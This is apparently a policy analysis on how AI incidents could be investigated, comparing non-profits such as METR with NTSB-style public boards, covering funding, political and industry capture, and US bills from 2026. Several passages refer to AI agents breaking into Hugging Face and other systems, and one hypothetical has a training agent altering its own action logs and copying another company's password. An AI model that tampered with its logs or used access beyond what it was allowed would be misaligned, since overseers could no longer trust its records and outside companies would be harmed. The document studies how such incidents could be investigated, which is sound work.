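METR does not take payment from developers. Its *Why donate?* says it also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and relies on a range of independent donors. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). When METR announced its $71 million in new commitments in August 2026, it listed investigating AI incidents among the uses.

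The roughly $400,000 of free computing that METR accepted from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry was less than 1 per cent of those commitments, so METR could probably have paid for it. But METR could not have bought everything OpenAI provided. Wijk and colleagues got through a huge volume of transcripts partly because OpenAI raised the limits on how fast they could use its model, and only OpenAI could supply the transcripts.

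The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 to promote outside audits of developers, has a similar policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Donors can exert pressure too. People who fund research on AI's dangers probably think AI is dangerous, and a series of reassuring reports might disappoint them. METR has published at least one result that such donors might not have hoped for, a trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Still, a non-profit that avoids developers' money by relying on a few foundations has reason to worry about which findings those foundations want.

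The legislature funds a public board, so companies cannot cut off its money, though the government can. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at chemical plants and, like the NTSB, cannot fine anyone. President Trump's first-term budgets repeatedly proposed closing it, but Congress kept funding it. His administration proposed closing it again in 2025. Even a proposal that Congress rejects can damage a small agency, because investigators may leave for other jobs before the vote. An administration can also weaken a board by leaving seats empty. For more than a year from 2020, only one of the Chemical Safety Board's five seats was filled.

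### Appointment and dismissal

A developer cannot dismiss METR's staff, but it can decide whom to let into its offices and could object to a particular researcher without giving a public reason.

NTSB members serve five-year terms, and the law allows the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 5 May 2025 a White House official emailed Alvin Brown, the board's vice chairman, to say that his position was terminated immediately. The email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Experts could not remember a similar firing at the NTSB, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). The White House later said the decision was based on performance.

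In March 2026 the White House removed a second member, Todd Inman, a Republican who had spoken for the board at the scene of the Washington collision. It cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called his removal "a political hit job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026). The NTSB was probably in no position to be much less friendly to the President. Its statement, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*, defended the integrity of its investigations and thanked him for "his continuing support of our agency".

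Brown sued, arguing that the President had broken the law on removals and had acted from a racial motive. While his case was pending, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed FTC commissioner, that Congress cannot protect such commissioners from removal at will. The Court reasoned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it. On the same day, 29 June 2026, the Court let members of the Federal Reserve Board keep their protection because of its "distinct historical tradition", a tradition that a new AI board could hardly claim.

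On 31 October a federal judge dismissed Brown's case, holding that NTSB members, like FTC commissioners, wield executive power, even though the NTSB cannot write safety rules. She dismissed a second suit, against the man who had taken Brown's seat, for the same reasons, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*. A higher court could still disagree, but for now an NTSB member's fixed term sets the latest date the job can end and gives little protection against removal before then.

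An AI board would probably face the same problem. The Supreme Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and sending a subpoena to OpenAI could well count. A board that could only ask for evidence might have a stronger case for protecting its members from removal, but it would give up a public board's main advantage over METR.

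Neither removal shows that the White House was trying to change the result of an investigation. Brown blamed discrimination, and the accusations against Inman concerned his conduct. In January 2026, eight months after Brown's removal, the board still listed a federal agency, the FAA, first in the probable cause of the Washington collision. But the FAA failures it described went back to 2013 and spanned several administrations, so the finding is weak evidence that members would embarrass the President who can dismiss them.

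### Cases and access

A non-profit without legal powers can investigate only what a developer shows it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has described a similar difficulty with its proposal to let outsiders examine training runs. As MINT Research summarises the argument, a developer already looks for the failures that hurt its product, and its own engineers are best able to find them. Outsiders are most useful for the failures the developer has least reason to examine. If developers choose the cases, they may, even in good faith, choose those where outside help matters least.

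The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident, so an airline or a senator gains nothing by asking it to skip one. An AI board would have to choose among cases, so politicians could press it to investigate one company's incident and ignore another's. Published criteria would help outsiders judge the board's choices. They could not do this when the Cyber Safety Review Board passed over the SolarWinds hack.

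Public boards can also depend on the government for access to evidence. When a company defies an NTSB subpoena, the board can ask the Attorney General, a member of the President's cabinet, to sue. A government that wanted to protect an AI developer could therefore leave the board's subpoena power intact but be slow to enforce it.

### What a severe report costs its author

OpenAI could redact the Hugging Face report, but the public got to read it. Google had more control over the results of a test that AVERI ran on one of its smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the summer of 2026. Encryption kept Google from seeing AVERI's questions, but AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and neither side published a safety score, according to MINT Research. Even when readers know about arrangements like these, they cannot see what an investigator toned down without being asked.

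Suppose an investigator has two accurate ways to word a finding, and the sharper one would be more useful to readers by an amount *v*. The sharper wording also lowers the chance of another invitation by *p*, and the investigator values the next investigation at *W*. It is worth using only if

*v > pW*.

If another invitation is worth *W* = 100 to the investigator, and sharper wording would reduce the chance of getting one from 80 to 75 per cent, the investigator's expected loss is 5. An investigator who thinks this way will soften any finding for which the sharper wording is worth less than 5 to readers. This can happen without any request from the company, and even if the company is willing to accept criticism, because the investigator responds to what it expects the company to do.

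Investigators with honest motives still face this pressure. One who wants more incidents examined for the public's sake may value the next invitation more than one who only wants to keep a job, which makes *W* higher and the temptation greater. Other developers will also read the report, so *p* has to include the chance that one of them decides never to invite any investigator.

METR has been unusually open about how its ties to companies affect its writing. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that the fear of deterring developers affected their drafting, and explain that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They say they stand by their substantive claims.

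This reply is believable, given how much the report revealed about OpenAI's agents, but it covers only the claims the authors made. The inequality predicts that the largest findings will survive and that the losses will come in emphasis, tone and smaller findings the authors leave out. Outsiders cannot measure those losses without the drafts.

METR also has an incentive to be severe enough for its reports to be worth having. Developers invite investigators partly to gain credibility, and they gain none from an investigator with a reputation for being soft. The incentive is stronger for large matters than for small ones, because readers would notice if METR ignored an attack by 700 agents but would not notice a missing adjective.

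A public board can investigate without a company's invitation, so it has less to lose by offending one. But its members may want another term, and its staff need next year's budget, both of which depend on the President or Congress. The board may therefore be reluctant to criticize the government, just as a voluntary body may be reluctant to criticize a developer whose invitation it needs.

### Staff who move between the two sides

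Investigators need people who understand how developers train models, and most of those people work for developers. elizabethbarnes writes that METR has to hire and pay staff who might otherwise work at frontier developers, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of training. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Former employees know which questions to ask, but they may also have friends at the company, shares in it or a grudge against it. A researcher who hopes to work there next year has a reason to soften criticism of the company, regardless of the non-profit's policy on donations.

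In aviation, people also move from the industry to the body that investigates it. Brown's replacement, John DeLeeuw, had been American Airlines' top safety executive. He took office in March 2026, about seven weeks after the vote on the Washington collision, which involved a jet flying for American. Michael Graham, then the vice chairman, had come from the aircraft maker Textron Aviation (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). So two of the board's four members that summer had managed safety for the kind of company it investigates.

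Either kind of body can require staff to sell their shares, stay out of cases involving a former employer, and wait a year or two before joining a company they have investigated. In a field this small, each of these rules leaves fewer people willing to take the job. A waiting period would be especially hard on METR, whose staff can often find work at several of the companies it studies.

### Two kinds of capture

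Political scientists say an investigator has been captured when it comes to serve the interests of the people it is supposed to watch. Capture by an industry is usually gradual. Investigators spend their days with the company's engineers, depend on them for explanations, and start to share their view of what is normal. They may come to regard an agent that breaks a rule during a test as an ordinary nuisance of AI research. They become mildly lenient towards the whole industry without anyone ordering them to.

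Politicians can influence a public board much faster, by replacing its members or cutting its budget, and they can push for leniency or harshness. A government might want a gentle report on a company it favours and a harsh one on a company whose chief executive has criticised it. A politically captured board with subpoena power could use a safety investigation to search a rival's files, whereas METR, a non-profit, cannot enter a company that refuses it.

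Protecting a board from capture by politicians can make capture by industry more likely, and vice versa. A board funded by developers is safer from budget cuts by hostile politicians, but it has more reason to keep the developers happy. Close supervision by elected officials makes it harder for a board to drift towards the industry's view, but it gives those officials more ways to interfere. A country can also face both kinds of capture at once, since an industry can lobby the politicians who appoint the board.

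### Can a government investigate an industry it promotes?

Critics of public investigation can point to the American government's own AI testing body. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, under President Biden. In June 2025 President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, recast it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and its tasks included guarding against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. The center still tests models, but an investigator there would be writing about companies whose interests the Commerce Department defends abroad.

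The same department promoted aviation in the 1920s, and it stopped publishing full reports on air crashes when the airlines objected. On this argument, a government that sees AI as a source of growth and military strength will avoid hard questions, especially when the answers could help a foreign competitor or justify a new law.

A legislature can try to protect investigators from government pressure by putting them in a separate body, giving its members fixed terms and requiring it to publish. Congress did most of this for aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board has often criticised the government. Since *Slaughter*, fixed terms have offered much weaker protection in the United States, though the ruling doesn't affect boards in other countries. A duty to publish still helps, although it does little about cases the board never opens. If the law requires a board to vote in public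 and release its evidence, a President who wants a milder conclusion has to find members who will defend it to people who can read the same evidence.

### Safeguards for each kind of body

An endowment would free a non-profit from annual fundraising, but it would have to be very large. If an investigator cost $400,000 a year and the endowment paid out 4 per cent a year, $71 million would support about seven investigators. Supporting 35 people, roughly METR's size when its chief executive described its hiring problems, would take $350 million. An endowment also would not secure access, and METR depends on access more than on any one donor.

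With a pooled levy, every large developer pays into one fund and someone else chooses the investigator. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding for audits, under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. He cited financial auditing as a warning of what can happen when auditors gradually come to take money from the companies they check. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028. This suggests that each company will choose its own auditor, which Brundage's rule would forbid. A levy could also fund a public board. The levy would have to be compulsory, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a single withdrawal could remove a fifth of the budget.

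Developers can publish their access terms before the work starts, as Anthropic did with its plan for METR's inquiry in September. Critics can then object to a narrow set of dates while there is still time to change it. A contract would be better still if it guaranteed the investigator access for several years and the developer could not cancel it after an unwelcome report. This would be the non-profit's equivalent of a fixed term. While it lasted, *p* would be close to zero for that developer, and the investigator could write more freely.

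A statement on redactions covers what the company cut, but not what the investigator softened or left out from caution. The company and the investigator could give the first full draft to someone they both trust, such as a retired judge, who would say publicly whether the final version had become misleadingly mild. Public boards need a similar statement when the government removes classified material.

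Congress has to look for substitutes for protected terms on American public boards. The Congressional Research Service lists several that remain available, including Senate approval of members, quorum requirements, and supermajority votes. On a board divided between the parties, a supermajority requirement could force the majority to win over at least one member from the other side.

A quorum requirement can backfire. The NTSB needs three members to act, and Ryan reported in August that Graham's retirement on 2 October would leave only three unless someone filled a seat first. If the board had only three members, the President could stop its work by dismissing one.

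Congress might have more success protecting the staff who run investigations. *Slaughter* did not settle whether the law can still protect "inferior officers", who work under the head of an agency, from dismissal. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the first district court to consider the question afterwards upheld their protection. A chief investigator whom the President could not easily dismiss could at least finish collecting the evidence, even if the members who voted on it had changed.

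Board members can also publish dissenting opinions. A dissent shows readers that someone who saw all the evidence reached a different conclusion, and where to start looking. But a President who can remove members at will can remove the likely dissenters before the vote. Non-profits could allow dissents too, by letting each named investigator add a signed note to the report. The developer's right to redact confidential details would have to be narrow enough to leave the disagreement in.

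## Designs that combine public powers with outside expertise

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give a public body legal power to obtain evidence and let outside specialists help interpret it. This is an attempt to get around the problem that a developer can redact what METR writes about it. Some of the proposals also try to limit the problem that a President can replace the members of a public board. They disagree on many other points, including whether the body should be able to order developers to make changes.

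### Two boards before Congress

Senator Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The President would appoint its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to the same party. Johnson reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and that its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It could also examine near misses and gaps in the government's own oversight. Like the NTSB, it would not assign legal fault.

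The board would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for organisations and individuals to report near misses.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced it in the House on 18 November. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Infosecurity Magazine mentions rules on access to information, but neither account mentions subpoena power. Without that power, the board could face the same refusals as the old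 Cyber Safety Review Board.

Congress was still arguing about whether new laws were needed. House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, Johnson reported on 2 December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

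### Proposals from researchers

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and work with outside experts such as METR. They also propose limits on investigations for developers' benefit. Common Dreams quotes their suggestions that investigations should "open only upon clear triggers and be bound to the incident", that the law should protect certain confidential information, and that one agency should have priority over the others.

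If a court read "bound to the incident" narrowly, the limit to a single incident might keep a public investigator from examining earlier events, as OpenAI's terms did with METR and Redwood. A better rule would limit investigators to the causes of an incident, however old.

GovAI makes seven recommendations for changing the reporting laws in American states and the EU. Developers would have to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data and make it easier to attribute an agent's actions. A sufficiently serious incident or near miss would lead to an independent investigation, whether or not the developer wanted one. The developer would then have to plan how to fix what had failed, and someone would check that it had made the fixes and that the rest of the industry had learned from what happened. The seventh recommendation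 is to try out safe harbours, which legally protect those who report or cooperate from some penalties.

Attribution matters because a victim often cannot tell whose agent has broken in. OpenAI reported the Australian breach in September, but according to Johnson it had happened in June. If the agents had carried reliable identification, Australian officials might have been able to call OpenAI in June.

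The most demanding proposal is Ortega's 2025 scheme, which would require a developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit a flaw in real software. If such a person does so with the model's help, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of learning of the incident, even if the person did no damage.

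This is a clever way to define a near miss, because the developer's own claims determine what it must report. But it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since a vague security case would leave them with very few incidents to report. The agency would therefore have to check the cases before relying on them.

The agency would then investigate, with wide freedom to query the model, some access to its internals, and access to the relevant documents. It could require every relevant developer to make the improvements it identified, a power that neither of the boards before Congress would have.

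### Bills without an investigator

Other bills would supply parts of an investigating system. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Developers would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, defined more broadly than in California to include losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. But the federal office receiving the reports would have no power to demand documents or question staff, and the bill would override parts of state incident-reporting laws. OpenAI supports the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Audits might find weak safeguards before an incident, but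 the bill would not require auditors to explain an incident after it happened.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous model. A developer that ignored an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. The provision most useful to investigators would require developers to report incidents within 15 days and preserve the model's weights and activity records. OpenAI disclosed its role in an attack on Hugging Face two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) points out that this attack might not qualify as a covered incident, because those generally have to occur outside structured testing.

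Moran has also proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give developers of models designated by the Commerce Department seven days to report an attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers could file what they knew at first and add details later, so they would have less need to investigate an event before deciding whether the law covers it.

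The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) defines an AI safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, which includes near misses. The bill would let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics voluntarily send confidential reports to a federal standards agency. It would also set up an AI Risk Board to design technical evaluations and recommend good practice, rather than to investigate incidents.

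The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an investigator could not use its pledge on outside evaluators to compel a developer to hand over transcripts.

### A new board or an existing agency

A board inside CISA could start work sooner than one set up from scratch, because CISA already has staff, offices and secure computers. A companion bill to the ROOT CAUSE Act would let CISA recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories in a trial programme. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), drafted by CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, would similarly have kept that board within the department and made it permanent.

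The department later dismissed that board's members, which is also the best argument against putting another board there. Congress could now make the board mandatory, but its members would still work inside an agency whose performance they might have to judge. CISA helps protect federal civilian networks. If an AI agent broke into one, the investigation would have to cover CISA's advice and monitoring, much as the Washington investigation covered the FAA's route design. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict.

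The Commerce Department would be a more awkward place to put an investigator, since it promotes American AI companies abroad. Markey's board would be an independent body that coordinated with the commerce secretary. How independent it remained would depend on whether coordination meant exchanging information or asking for permission.

Congress doesn't have to get the structure right the first time. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the NTSB took decades to reach its present form, after serious battles over its membership, size and independence. A board inside CISA could later leave its parent agency, as the NTSB did. But an early failure or closure could persuade people that the whole idea was mistaken.

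### Recommendations or orders

The history of ADS-B In, the traffic receiver that the NTSB has recommended since 2008, illustrates the case for letting investigators give orders. AI developers release new models every few months, so a recommendation left unadopted for 18 years would be useless. Under Ortega's scheme, an agency that traced an incident to a weakness shared by several developers could order all of them to fix it.

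However, the scheme cites the NTSB's investigations and the FAA's rule-making as precedents but gives both jobs to one agency. In aviation, separate bodies do these jobs, for good reasons. An engineer who explains a mistake to the NTSB knows that her interviewer cannot impose a costly change on her employer. An agency that gives orders also has past decisions to defend. If it required every developer to install a certain kind of monitor and the monitor later missed an attack, the agency would be investigating its own decision.

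Congress could give the power to issue orders to a body other than the investigator. An investigating board might recommend a repair, for example, while Homeland Security held the emergency power in the Kill Switch Act. Another option is GovAI's repair plans, under which the developer chooses the remedy, because it understands its systems best, but has to write it down and let somebody check it. Checking the plan is a modest power, but no outsider had even that over OpenAI's planned fixes after the July attack.

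### What a non-profit would do

The simplest arrangement is for the public board to hire a non-profit such as METR as a contractor. The board would subpoena the evidence, and METR's researchers would help analyze it. The researchers would no longer need the developer's goodwill to see the transcripts, and the developer would lose its right to edit their findings. However, the board could decide not to publish their analysis, so the contract should let METR publish its own technical report under the same secrecy rules as the board's.

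METR's other work could conflict with helping a public board investigate incidents. Six of its employees now have broad access to Anthropic's internal systems. If Anthropic had a serious incident, a board would want their knowledge, but Anthropic did not give them access to prepare for a compulsory inquiry. Other developers might refuse to admit METR if its staff could return a year later as part of an inquiry with subpoena powers. METR could assign different people to the two kinds of work, but it has only a few dozen employees, which limits how far it can separate them.

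Alternatively, a government could accredit non-profits and give them their own legal right of access, close to what Morgan Plummer asked Congress for in December. California has begun to set up parts of such a system. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029, IAPP reports. Neither law creates investigators, but a state that approves model assessors could use similar tests to approve incident investigators.

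An accredited investigator would not have to wait for an invitation. If developers could choose from a list of accredited bodies, however, a lenient body would get more work than a strict one. Having the agency assign cases would remove this incentive to be lenient, but the agency would also gain the power to withdraw accreditation from a body whose findings embarrassed the government.

American courts also limit how far Congress can hand government powers to private organisations. A version of this problem came up in 2024, when the Department of Homeland Security wanted the Cyber Safety Review Board to have subpoena power although some of its members worked full-time for private companies (The Washington Times, 2024). A company has reason to object if a competitor's employee can demand its files. The objection would be weaker against METR, which does not sell AI models, and Congress could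 avoid it altogether by having a public official sign every demand.

A large private profession may not be worth building for so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with roughly five frontier companies, a government-run assessor could carry out pre-release safety assessments faster and more independently than a private system created from nothing. Incidents are harder to staff for than releases because nobody knows when the next incident will come. A board might therefore employ a small permanent team and keep contracts ready with outside experts for busy months.

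No new law is needed if a non-profit remains the sole investigator and gets access only by consent. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' own association, similarly describes voluntary exchanges between developers and government as informal and "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". This works well for warnings that both sides want to exchange. Markey is concerned with the other cases, arguing that the public cannot depend on "companies with little incentive to disclose their failures".

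### Safe harbours and the people harmed

A safe harbour is meant to change that incentive. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. The pairing matters because developers have little to gain from having a penalty waived if the penalty is small.

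Suppose an incident costs another company $30 million, and the developer responsible thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone will trace the loss to its model. The developer would pay $30 million in compensation if it reported the incident, but would expect to pay only $9 million if it stayed silent. The law could add a fine for concealment and spare developers that come forward. But the fine would have to exceed $70 million to make reporting cheaper, because a 30 per cent chance of paying $100 million in compensation and fines has an expected cost of $30 million. An offer to waive California's $1 million fine would barely affect the decision.

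The law could also free the reporting developer from paying compensation. This would give the developer a strong reason to report, but the victim would receive no compensation from it, even after learning what had happened. It is hard to explain to a company that has lost $30 million why it should bear the loss so that others can learn from the incident. The Institute for Security and Technology wants liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

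Narrower legal protections for developers that report incidents would do less harm to victims. Congress could keep an investigator's report out of damages suits, as it does with NTSB reports, and leave victims free to prove the same facts from other evidence. It could also waive fines for developers that report promptly, while preserving every claim for compensation. Immunity is easiest to justify for near misses, because no victim loses a claim. Near misses are also the incidents that outsiders are least likely to discover without the developer's help, so GovAI's trial could begin with them. A trial is appropriate because nobody has yet shown how AI developers respond to such an offer.

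Confidentiality can deprive victims of information as well as money. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted the agents' activity records released for independent study, according to TechRepublic. A law that kept a developer's transcripts secret in return for its cooperation might have prevented this. Yet OpenAI cannot reasonably claim that some of these records, such as a list of stolen credentials, are trade secrets. One compromise would be to give a victim every record of what the agents did on the victim's systems and restrict only the parts that reveal how the developer trained them.

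### Two test cases

The attack on Hugging Face is the easier case because the company had announced it. In a harder, hypothetical case, an unreleased agent finds a way during training to alter the logs of its own actions. It copies a password that would open another company's systems, but the run ends before it uses the password. An engineer notices a week later and closes the gap, and nobody outside the developer knows about it.

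| Design | Attack on Hugging Face | Hidden near miss | What investigators could see | Who could cut the report | What the developer must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, as in 2026 | Outsiders came by invitation | Nobody learns unless the developer tells them | What the developer agrees to show | The developer | Nothing |
| Markey's board | Could open a case if Hugging Face falls within its remit | Learns only from a voluntary report | What it can subpoena | The board | Nothing, but the board recommends |
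| ROOT CAUSE board | Could open a case by majority vote | Unlikely to learn of it | Depends on the rules for access | The board, under rules on sensitive material | Nothing, but the board recommends |
| Arnold and Llerena's body | Could open a case if a trigger covers it | Learns only if a reporting duty covers it | Documents, testimony and the systems themselves | The body, under confidentiality law | No power to give orders described |
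| GovAI's recommendations | Reportable, with a required investigation if serious enough | The same | At least the data that developers must keep | Left open | Must plan and carry out a repair |
| Ortega's agency | Covered only in part | Not covered, because the model is unreleased | The model, some of its internals and documents | Left open | Must make the changes the agency requires |

The Hugging Face incident would have become public under any of these designs, which differ mainly in what investigators could ask for next. With a subpoena, a board could have found out who approved the restart on 7 July. It could also have tried to make OpenAI rerun its locked-away research model under supervision, which METR and Redwood could not do.

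Markey's board might first have had to establish that it had jurisdiction over the case. Johnson describes its remit as hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov says the remit also covers other systems, particularly those supporting critical infrastructure. Hugging Face hosts AI models for many companies, so a board could argue that it falls within the remit, but a reluctant developer's lawyers could dispute this for months. A clause explicitly covering any unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent would avoid the dispute.

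Ortega's scheme covers only publicly released systems. GPT-5.6 Sol was one, so its part in the attack might have weakened a claim in its security case and required a report within 24 hours. But the scheme would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model, which carried out most of the attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write security cases for systems they use internally, and after the July 2026 attack that extension looks necessary.

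Most of the designs fail at the first step in the case of the hidden near miss, because a board cannot subpoena records of an event it doesn't know about. Markey's anonymous reporting system could help if the engineer used it. She might describe an agent that could alter its own logs, without naming her employer. The board would then know that some developer had a serious problem, but not which one to subpoena. There are only a few frontier developers, so the board could ask all of them about it, and her employer would have to answer honestly or lie to a federal investigator.

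A duty to report would be more dependable. Under GovAI's recommendations, the developer would have to disclose the event even though it happened in training and harmed nobody. Moran's reporting bill might also cover the event as an attempt to evade oversight, if the Commerce Department had designated the model. Either approach would still need an investigator with legal powers, because otherwise the government would have no way to test the developer's account.

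Even the strictest reporting duty would have produced no report if the engineer had noticed nothing. Developers have to search their own records before they can report what is in them. Anthropic, for example, found its January break-in seven months late. A duty to keep data helps only if somebody reads it, so Congress could require regular searches of preserved transcripts and let an outside evaluator check a sample, though that would be closer to an audit than to an investigation.

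### Objections

Public inquiries are slow. Herr notes that investigations of air crashes and oil spills can take years, and an AI developer might have replaced the model several times by then. A board can partly address this by warning people before its final report, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision, and by using outside experts, who can often start sooner than newly hired officials. A statutory deadline would be a poor substitute for staff, because an investigator with too few people would publish whatever it had when time ran out. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a similar problem with a plan under which developers could release a model if the government had not finished testing it in time, so the testing requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity.

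Developers also fear leaks. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting confidential information by law and giving one agency priority, which should reduce the number of offices holding copies of the same files. Warner would require members of the proposed AI Risk Board to hold security clearances and publicly disclose their financial ties. Clearances would not stop a break-in, so the most sensitive records might still have to stay in the developer's offices.

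Politicisation is harder to prevent. Markey's limit of three members from one party would stop a President from filling all five seats with allies, but it would not protect the other two members from dismissal if courts apply the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* to the new board. The ROOT CAUSE Act relies partly on published selection criteria and regular oversight by Congress. Its requirement for a majority vote prevents one zealous member from targeting a company, but it also lets a majority shield a company from investigation. Arnold and Llerena's "clear triggers" guard against this better if they require the body to open a case rather than allow it to, because a President's appointees would then have to break the law to avoid investigating.

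The FTC, state attorneys general and a Senate subcommittee are already asking about OpenAI's agents, so some critics would question the need for another inquiry. House Democrats have also considered a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP. Arnold and Llerena would give the new body priority so that investigators did not duplicate one another's work. That priority should cover only first access to evidence and witnesses. If prosecutors or regulators had to wait for the safety report, a company could use a slow safety inquiry to delay a faster legal one. Congress would also be reluctant to restrict its own committees, so some overlap would remain.

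Foreign developers are a more serious gap. An American board could not easily enforce a subpoena against a company in China with no American staff or property. It could still question American companies that use foreign models. ExecutiveGov reports that House Republicans have been examining the use of Chinese-developed models in American products since April 2026. But questioning American companies would produce records of what a model did for its American users, and very little about how its developer trained it. GovAI's recommendations address both American states and the EU, which at least extends the idea to a second large market.

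The investigators at OpenAI had the transcripts but could not run the main model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, raise almost the opposite problem. Anyone can run the model as often as they like, but the transcripts belong to the operator, who may have deleted them or be impossible to find. A board could subpoena the operator if it could identify them. Otherwise it would have to test the model in similar situations and ask the developer, wherever it was based, what the training had rewarded.
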